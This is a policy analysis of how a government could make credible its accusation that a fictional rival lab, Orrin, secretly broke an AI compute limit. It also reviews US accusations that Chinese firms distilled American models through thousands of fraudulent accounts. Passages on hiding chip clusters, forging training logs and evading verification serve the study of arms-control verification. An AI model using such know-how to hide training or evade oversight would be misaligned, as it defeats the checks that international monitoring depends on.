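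Some purchase records are already public. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that China's military published over three years. Another government could check the paper's conclusions against the same documents. Private records are riskier to disclose because they might identify a supplier or an informant.

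Estimates of illegal purchases are much less certain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Running together at the speed assumed for B's data center, 140,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, but 10,000 would need more than nine months.

More is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company but had found the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. It has since located many more. By December 3, 2026, it estimated that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Even when Epoch AI finds a site, it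 often cannot tell which company is using the chips.

### Intercepts, insiders and copied files

People inside Orrin would know what the chips were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that states could look for secret projects by intercepting communications, interviewing researchers and people close to them, and using financial records to detect hiring or chip rentals. An engineer might know the run's purpose, its size and how well the model had performed in tests, or only some of these.

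A secret digital recording or document may also become less convincing as AI makes forgery easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will spread disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications, and concludes that human sources will become more important. That may be true for A's own analysts, who can meet a source repeatedly and test what he says. The source's account helps the minister much less, because she will probably never meet him.

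Files from Orrin's network could contain nearly everything A wanted to prove. A training log might record the dates and the number of parameters and tokens processed. Anyone could then estimate the total FLOP with the usual formula, six times the parameters times the tokens. The minister's experts could also compare the log with the photographs. If the log showed 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at a site with 57,000 H100s, they would know something was wrong, because those chips would need about 188 days.

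Such a check would catch only a careless forgery, because a competent forger would choose figures that fit the building, and the minister would have no original file to compare with A's copy.

### Tests of a released model

If Orrin released a model to the public, A and the minister could both test it. The test results would be the only evidence about a model's abilities that A could publish without exposing a source. They would show at least some of what the model could do, though a poor result might mean only that the testers had asked the wrong questions.

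A model's capabilities would reveal little about the size of its training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model with 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4 percent of the fictional limit. Allen, in testimony to a US House committee, pointed out that DeepSeek's figure covered only the final successful run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. A capable model is therefore poor evidence that a single run broke a FLOP limit, though it would be much better evidence of a breach if the agreement limited capability instead.

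| Evidence | What it can prove | What disclosure would expose | Could another state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | The site exists and could use roughly a certain amount of power | Little if the picture is commercial; otherwise the quality of A's satellites | Yes, by buying its own pictures |
| Thermal images | Equipment was running when the image was taken | Little if the image is commercial | Yes, if a commercial satellite took an image at a useful time |
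| Electricity records | How much power the site used, and when | Whoever supplied unpublished records | Only if the utility publishes them or cooperates |
| Chip purchases | Who bought the chips, what type and how many | Possibly a supplier or an informant | Partly, through public records or the seller |
| Intercepts | What managers said about the run | The communications A can read | Only with its own intercepts or other sources |
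| Insiders | The run's size and purpose, as far as the person knows | The person | Rarely, unless it can question the person or has another source |
| Files from the developer's network | The exact size of the run and the results of internal tests | A's access to the network, and perhaps its hacking tools | It can check whether the figures are consistent, but usually not whether the files are real |
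| Tests of a released model | Some of what the model can do | Nothing secret | Yes, by repeating the tests |

### Why capability is hard to prove

Testing does not help if the model is still secret, as it would be during the run at Orrin. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that outsiders cannot try an unreleased model, so a rival may have to steal it to learn what it can do. A can learn little about the size of the run from the data center, and even less about the model's abilities.

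If A did steal the model, it could let the minister's experts run it. They could see its abilities and count its parameters, but they couldn't count the tokens Orrin used to train it. A standard model with one trillion parameters passes the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, but stays within it if training stops at 10 trillion.

The experts would also need to know that the model was really Orrin's. Scher and Thiergart describe this as one of the main difficulties when one state tests another's AI, even when both cooperate. A stolen copy would be harder to authenticate, because B would have strong reason to deny that it was genuine.

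Sharing the model could also create the danger that the limit was meant to prevent. Each government that received a copy could use it, lose it to hackers or train it further. Publishing only the model's output might also be dangerous. Lohn noted that AI developers hold thousands of undisclosed software vulnerabilities. If A published a working attack that Orrin's model had discovered, experts could confirm that it worked, but criminals could use it. Publishing only the model's score on a hacking test would be much safer, but the minister would again have to trust A.

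Evidence about a training run can reveal other secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified this problem in arms control, where observing whether a state complies can also reveal things it has good reason to protect. An article in War on the Rocks applies the problem to AI. Orrin's training log might both prove the breach and teach other developers how to build a similar model. A might accept this if the minister were the only reader, but it would have a strong reason not to put the log online.

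### The chance of finding a secret run

A state can disclose a rival's secret training run only if it finds one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that states might want to verify, including claims about the properties of training runs, test results and the amount of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to verify such claims for projects that use thousands of chips for months. One uses security features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

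Baker and colleagues note that states have used intelligence for verification before and may be able to do so without the other side's consent. But they consider its effectiveness unclear and its findings "harder for third parties to verify." They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six proposals. The proposals therefore do not solve A's problem with the minister, although a whistleblower or an inspector might give her evidence that did not come from A's spies.

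Whether satellites would find an AI data center depends largely on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think they can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. This figure comes from one public study, in which a computer program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought this would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

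Whether that is good enough depends on the compute limit. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would take 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give A several months to notice the run. But the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents, far too small for satellites to find reliably, could pass the lowest limit in 29 days.

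Scher and Thiergart expect states to have more success tracking chips from the factory than searching for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the small number of factories makes new chips relatively easy to follow, but they estimate that on the order of a million existing chips may still be unaccounted for after a thorough search. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and no evidence suggests that anyone has assembled one.

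In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay the creation of superintelligent AI. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that, if China began a year before the agreement and both sides acted competently, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The project gave this range an 80 percent probability but said that its team had different intuitions and remained very uncertain.

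That share of today's 20.2 million leading chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. At the speed assumed for B's data center, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days to five months. So even the smallest diversion in the range could be enough for an illegal run.

These estimates concern how large a project could become before someone found it or had clear proof, not the chance of finding a particular project. That chance could be fairly high even if every method were unreliable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that no single method is foolproof but that several can cover one another's weaknesses. If three methods each had an independent 40 percent chance of detecting the run at Orrin, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeded. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because interviews, informants and whistleblowers all depend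 on somebody at Orrin being willing to talk.

A could also detect the training run long before it had "unambiguous evidence." The call between Reyl and Veld might convince A's analysts but not the minister.

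## What the United States has disclosed about Chinese AI companies

Since 2025, US officials have accused Chinese AI companies of obtaining banned American chips and copying American models. The first accusations came from anonymous officials. On September 8, 2026, three federal agencies named six companies in a public document. This is the closest real case to A's problem with Orrin, although none of the accusations concerned a training limit.

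### What officials told Reuters about chips

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official said that DeepSeek had tried to get around the ban through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but would not say whether it had succeeded. The official also accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and said that Chinese military procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times, according to *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, Air Freight News' reprint of the Reuters story.

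Outsiders might have been able to check the procurement records, but Reuters could not verify them. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully purchased H800 chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since evidence of it could lead to tighter controls. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s obtained after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that another AI company's chief executive had claimed. China's Defense Ministry called the accusation about military work a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

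The next claim concerned Blackwell, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip. In December 2025, the news site The Information reported that smugglers had dismantled equipment in foreign data centers and shipped the chips to China for DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew, according to *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

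The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. If so, their absence from the model would not count against the accusation. The official's statement adds little to The Information's report unless the government had its own source, and readers could not tell whether it did.

Later reporting supports only part of the claim. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, wrote that DeepSeek had tried to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. He pointed out that Chinese companies have older Nvidia chips as well as smuggled ones, so DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Nvidia chips without using Blackwells.

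### The memo and the cable of April 2026

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, published a memo about distillation on April 23, 2026. He wrote that the government had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo did not name any companies.

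The next day, the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world, telling diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), the cable named DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork" for further action. The department sent a separate message for diplomats to deliver to Beijing as a demarche, a formal statement of a government's concerns.

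Reuters had seen the cable by the day it was dated, so Beijing could read its main points in the press. Any evidence diplomats showed their host governments is still secret, and they may have had little to show. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* observed that the public debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted American companies.

### What the companies found in their logs

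Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, made the most detailed of these disclosures. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic also explained in general terms how it had identified the companies. It compared network addresses and information attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behavior. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. It would be unusual for thousands of unrelated customers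 to switch at the same time, though any one of them might move to a better model.

In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. OpenAI told Congress it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

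A foreign government could not check Anthropic's accusations without seeing the logs. Anthropic published neither the account records nor the names of the researchers, perhaps partly to protect its detection methods and its customers' privacy. It was also an interested party, because it competes with the companies it accused and already supported export controls on chips. It argued in its post that distillation strengthened the case for those controls.

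### What the September advisory showed

In September 2026, two intelligence agencies, the NSA and FBI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The document named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed American models that each had allegedly copied. It also described in general terms how the companies had hidden their identity and location by using intermediaries and spreading their requests across many accounts and services.

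| Claim | Support given | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The six companies sent large numbers of requests to American models | Lists of models and a description of the methods | The American companies, from their logs |
| They extracted "billions of tokens" in "millions" of exchanges | No calculation | The American companies |
| They used the answers to train particular models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The names of the models | Mainly the Chinese companies |
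| Distillation is the "core" of how they develop AI | The scale and sophistication of the campaigns | The Chinese companies |
| The Chinese government was "likely" aware | None stated with the judgment | Chinese officials |

The figure of billions of tokens could have come entirely from Anthropic rather than from secret intelligence. Anthropic had already reported about 45 million exchanges in total, which at only 100 tokens each would be 4.5 billion tokens. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had strongly supported the investigation. The agencies may also have had their own sources, but a reader should not count the advisory and the companies' statements as fully independent evidence.

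A large number of requests is not enough to show that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on nearly 15 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. This comparison probably understates the value of Claude's answers, because a small amount of carefully chosen material can matter a great deal late in training. Anthropic also saw only requests to its own models, and may have missed some of those. But to support the claim, the agencies would need evidence of how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without distillation.

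American logs also cannot show what a Chinese company did with the answers it received. The agencies said that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, to train Kimi K3. They must have either inferred this from the questions in the logs or had inside knowledge of Moonshot's work. Kratsios had suggested inside knowledge in July, when he wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distillation. He did not say how the government knew. If an employee provided the information, Moonshot could look for the source among the people who knew about the platform.

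The agencies' judgment that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns appears in both the summary and the section on attribution, without a source or a reason in either. If the agencies used "likely" as US intelligence analysts normally do, they meant a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Their claim is also much weaker than saying the government had ordered the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described leaders in Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it.

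Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published. It found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distill American models. The United States had also prepared a demarche to China on the subject in April. If American diplomats delivered it, the Chinese government knew about the accusations from then on, but that would not show what it knew in 2024.

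### Models that did not exist yet

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The companies' release dates do not fit this account.

| Month | DeepSeek released | American companies released |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | An updated V3 | |
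| May 2025 | An updated R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | An experimental V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | The final V3.2 | |

All the American models in this table are on the advisory's list for DeepSeek, and all came out after the original V3 and R1. Of the 12 models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time to help train V3 and R1. The list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano," which were not OpenAI's product names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

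The agencies may have meant "R1" and "V3" to include later versions. DeepSeek could have used every model on the list for the final V3.2, but only if the distillation continued well after mid-2025. If the mid-2025 end date is right, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 should not be on the list, unless DeepSeek had access to them before their release. So the sentence contains at least one mistake on any ordinary reading.

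The paragraph on MiniMax has a similar problem. It says MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax could have used it for M2.1, which followed in December. The most likely explanation for both passages is that somebody combined lists from different periods and used one model's name for its whole family.

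The accusations may still be true despite these mistakes, since Anthropic's logs are stronger evidence that DeepSeek queried Claude than the dates are evidence against it. But the release dates are among the few details in the advisory that any reader can check, so a skeptical official may reasonably wonder how carefully the agencies handled the rest. In Chaudoin and Lim's model, the official would add an error to the accuser's record. The drafters could avoid this by asking someone who knows the products to check every name and date before publication.

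The advisory also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of distilled data. The warning about what the figure covers is fair, but the agencies did not estimate the missing cost.

### How China replied

China has denied the accusations but defended distillation. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. No Chinese account of the meeting seems to be public.

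Later that month, after Kratsios accused Moonshot, China's Commerce Ministry said there was no evidence for the charges. Its one argument about the facts, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, was that the United States had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the releases of Chinese and American models, which presumably left little time for copying. But distillation may not always take many months. If MiniMax could redirect its requests to a new Claude model within a day, a developer might collect useful answers shortly before finishing its own model.

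China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the US cybersecurity advisory on September 9. It said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis," according to a translation published by Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use on Chinese models, and said it helps developing countries share in the benefits of AI. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the subject in talks between the two governments.

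China's Foreign Ministry replied separately that the country's progress came from self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out that the Foreign Ministry did not address any of the allegations against particular companies. The Commerce Ministry did not either, and neither reply seems to have mentioned the impossible dates. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on web data and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, but that statement does not cover Anthropic's or Google's models.

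The fullest Chinese criticism, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), was published in May, before the advisory. It argued that American researchers had long used distillation too. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, for example, were both trained on outputs of OpenAI's models. The article also noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and argued that distillation cannot supply the new model designs that DeepSeek and others have published.

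The point about design is a serious objection to the word "core," because DeepSeek would not learn how to build a more efficient model from Claude's answers. The charge of double standards is weaker. One of the article's main examples is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had released that model for others to use, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on its answers without permission. Breaking those terms may not be a crime. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, which helps explain why American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing.

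Some American companies also made it easier for China to present the dispute as one between American business interests. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with taking data without permission. The letter did not deny that Chinese companies had taken data this way.

### What other governments did

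The warnings' effect abroad is unclear. Many Western governments and some Asian ones have banned their officials from using DeepSeek, but they cited data privacy, according to Dawn. The Next Web reported in September, only a day after the advisory, that no European regulator had commented on the claim that Chinese companies had built their models on stolen capabilities. Governments may have responded in private.

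Singapore and Malaysia had acted on chips before the State Department official's claims appeared, so their actions were not clearly a response to American warnings either. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case that local media linked to Nvidia chips for DeepSeek. Malaysia began looking into a Chinese company's use of Nvidia servers that June.

Allied support for the distillation advisory was less visible than for some hacking accusations. On April 23, the same day as the White House memo, agencies from Britain and several other countries jointly published a warning about Chinese hackers, as Uren reported. The distillation advisory had only American authors. Washington may not have asked anyone to join, and allied agencies may have had nothing to add because the logs belonged to American companies. But a government reading the advisory did not have the reassurance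 of seeing other countries' names on it, as it did with the hacking warning.

Many governments also have a practical reason to ignore the cable. DeepSeek's models are cheap, and developers around the world use them. An undecided government loses little if a Chinese company copies Claude, and its country's businesses may benefit.

### Copying and dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and the State Department argued that distillation creates a wider danger. Anthropic said a distilled model was unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Other governments could test this on the Chinese models that anyone can download, but neither Anthropic's post nor the published parts of the cable included such a test. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied abilities including legal work, creative writing and answering questions.

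Reuters came closer to showing a security risk by using public records. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. Other governments can look up the same papers and patents without trusting American intelligence. These records show how some researchers used the outputs, but they do not establish that DeepSeek or Moonshot has built a dangerous model.

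The distillation case was also easier to investigate than a secret training run would be. The Chinese companies had to send their requests to American computers, and most of the models they allegedly trained are public. If Orrin trained its model on its own chips without querying anyone else's models, no foreign company would have logs of the training.

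## How a disclosure about AI training could be made more credible

A believes that the Orrin laboratory in B has used 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run, more than three times the limit. It wants the foreign minister of an undecided state to help press B to stop, but she has heard B's denial and knows that A would benefit if B stopped. A could give her evidence she can check, predict what B will do next, or ask its allies to look for the run themselves. It could also show the minister's experts more than it publishes, go through an international body, or confront B privately first.

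### A chain of evidence

Suppose the minister is skeptical and initially puts the chance that B has broken the limit at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of guilt | Belief that B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
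| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| A's accusation | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Satellite imagery | 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Independent confirmation by an ally | 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| B's refusal of an inspection | 3 | 6.75 | 87% |

The ratios are assumptions. A photograph of a large data center would justify a ratio of only about 1.2, so the 2 in the table is for stronger evidence, such as thermal images of equipment running in a building that B said was empty. With 1.2 instead of 2, the minister would finish at 80 percent.

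The ratio of 3 applies to an ally that has its own sources in B and would confirm the run 60 percent of the time if the run were real and 20 percent if it were not. An ally that has only read A's report would be almost as likely to agree if A were wrong as if A were right. If it would agree 84 percent of the time when the run was real and 80 percent when it was not, the ratio would be 1.05, and the minister's belief would rise from 43 to just 44 percent. The refused inspection would then raise it to 70 percent. If she mistook the ally's agreement for independent confirmation, she would reach 87 percent, which the evidence would not justify. The ally should therefore tell her whether it used its own sources, as the Dutch government did over Russia's 9M729 missile.

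She should also ask how many allies A approached. If A asked five and announced only that at least one had confirmed the run, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.5. Even if the run did not exist, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one of the five would confirm it by mistake.

Allies can also help by authenticating documents. On the night of January 31, 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took 55,000 pages of nuclear records and discs holding another 55,000 files. American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. Similar statements about Orrin's training log would help answer claims that it was forged. But Israel had less to lose by publishing than A might, because Iran would find the broken safes in the morning anyway. If A had copied the log without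 B noticing, publishing it could end A's access.

### Refusing an inspection for innocent reasons

The last step in the table assumes that B would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time if guilty and 30 percent if innocent. The second figure may be much too low, because inspections can reassure the other side but also give it a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check.

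An inspector at Orrin could learn how quickly B can assemble computing power, which sites do national security work, and how the laboratory organizes its training, so even an innocent B might refuse an inspection. If an innocent B would refuse 75 percent of the time, a guilty B would be only 1.2 times as likely to refuse, and a refusal would raise the minister's belief from 69 to 73 percent.

A refusal would be more telling if A asked for less access. Inspectors from a neutral state might count the chips and read a record of total computation without seeing the model. Daley calls this kind of separation "filterability" and argues that the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Whether this would work against a determined government is, in his view, conjecture.

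The request is also risky for A. On the original assumptions, B's agreement to an inspection would lower the minister's belief from 69 to 24 percent, even before anyone visited the site. The minister would be wrong to lower it that much if B had time to hide the evidence. Orrin planned to finish the run before the inspectors returned in May, so an offer to receive them in June should barely change the minister's belief.

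### A prediction with a date

A could use the same schedule to predict in early April that commercial thermal images would show Orrin's cooling equipment working almost continuously until late that month and mostly idle by May 1. If the chance of this were 60 percent with a secret run and 10 percent without one, a correct prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 6. It would raise the minister's estimate of the probability of a secret run from 43 to 82 percent, more than the ally's confirmation did. A failed prediction would lower her estimate to 25 percent. She could buy the images herself and choose the dates, so A could not select only the pictures that helped its case.

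But if A published the prediction, B could keep the chips busy with other work until June. B might also ask who knew the schedule, which would lead it to the tapped phone call.

A could instead give the minister the prediction in a sealed envelope. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so A could release the file in May and show that it had not rewritten the prediction. The minister would need to know that A had made only one prediction, because A could otherwise seal ten and open only the one that came true. Revealing the prediction could still expose the phone call.

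A sealed prediction also takes time to confirm. By the time the cooling equipment went quiet, Orrin would have finished its model. Daley warns that a system that detects a banned run only after a developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The prediction might help A win support for penalties, but it would not stop that run.

### Experts who see more than the public

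Daley proposes settling technical disputes about monitoring through a panel that has suitable clearances, or that both sides trust, when the tests are too sensitive to publish. The panel would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and their uncertainty.

A could adapt this by inviting engineers from several undecided states to read Orrin's training log in a guarded room and check whether the chips, dates and electricity use are consistent with each other. If A had also stolen the model, the engineers could test it there and publish only its scores, so that no other government received a dangerous system.

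The minister would then rely partly on people she had chosen, but A would still decide what they saw. Her engineers would learn more if they could also ask for reports that A's analysts had discounted, and if they were free to say publicly that they remained unconvinced. A would have to accept some risk of a leak, since a few of the engineers might come from states that depend on B.

### Passing the evidence to an international body

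Acton argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. A could give inspectors Orrin's location and its reasons for suspicion in confidence. If they found evidence of the run, they could publish that evidence without mentioning the informant.

States have disclosed intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Carnegie and Carson studied new data on these disclosures, along with the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

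The theory predicts the increase in sharing, since a state that is less afraid of exposure has less reason to stay silent. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better protection alone, because the rules against nuclear proliferation also became stronger in other ways after the 1991 Gulf War, and the end of the Cold War made it easier for states to act together.

Carnegie and Carson also warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence. A state with many spies and satellites can direct inspectors toward its rivals and keep quiet about its friends. The inspectors may judge each tip fairly and still produce a biased list of violators, because they cannot investigate what nobody reports. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness people expect of international organizations.

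Some governments have objected on similar grounds. Carnegie Endowment (2012) described critics of "intelligence-driven safeguards" who feared that Western countries would use the IAEA to spy on weaker states. It also discussed a document on Iran's nuclear program that was leaked to the Associated Press. The news agency said the leak came from officials of a country critical of the program who wanted to strengthen the case for stopping it. A state could similarly give inspectors evidence about AI training in confidence while leaking whatever suited it.

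An international finding is not purely technical either. According to another Carnegie Endowment article (2012), the IAEA's staff make technical and legal findings, but its board makes a political judgment about whether a state has broken its obligations. With no established definition of noncompliance, the board took more than two years to reach a formal finding on Iran, whereas Orrin could finish its run in less than four months.

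No comparable body exists for AI. If one did, Britain and A could each give it their own evidence about Orrin. Its staff might then be able to tell the minister, without naming either source, whether the two reports depended on the same memo.

### Confronting B privately first

If A approached B privately, B could explain or stop the run without public embarrassment. This would be particularly useful if Orrin had hidden the run from its own government. But B could also use the time to move the work elsewhere or look for A's informant, so A would want to collect its images and hear from its allies before it spoke to B.

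The United States and China have agreed to create a channel that might seem suited to such a disclosure. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal excluded chip export controls. Later that week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They used different names for the dialogue because the White House now calls AI "super intelligence."

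Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. As of November 17, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent had described it as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Accusing a rival of a secret training run would fall outside that purpose.

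The usual model for such a channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. They exchange messages around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026) pointed out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that those centers handle information about each government's own actions. In AI, companies hold most of the information, and some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. B's government might honestly deny a training run it knew nothing about. A's message would be useful only if B could demand an answer from Orrin.

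### What would count as a breach

The wording of an agreement affects how much A has to prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Orrin's run would be 370 times the 10²⁴ limit.

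The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under this rule, A would only have to prove that an undeclared building contained more than 16 such chips, not how large the run at Orrin was. A photograph of the site and purchase records might be nearly enough.

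The draft treaty relies openly on national intelligence. Coalition members would find hidden chips through spying, supply records, public information, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers. They could also use challenge inspections, in which one state requests an inspection of a suspicious site in another. They would detect banned research by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a dangerous project.

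Daley describes a less restrictive agreement, which would allow large runs if states declared them in advance and accepted monitoring.

| | Draft treaty | Daley's example | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Declare runs above an agreed size | Warn of serious incidents |
| Evidence | Chip monitoring, national intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Tamper-evident records, chip inventories and other monitoring | Whatever each government chooses to report |
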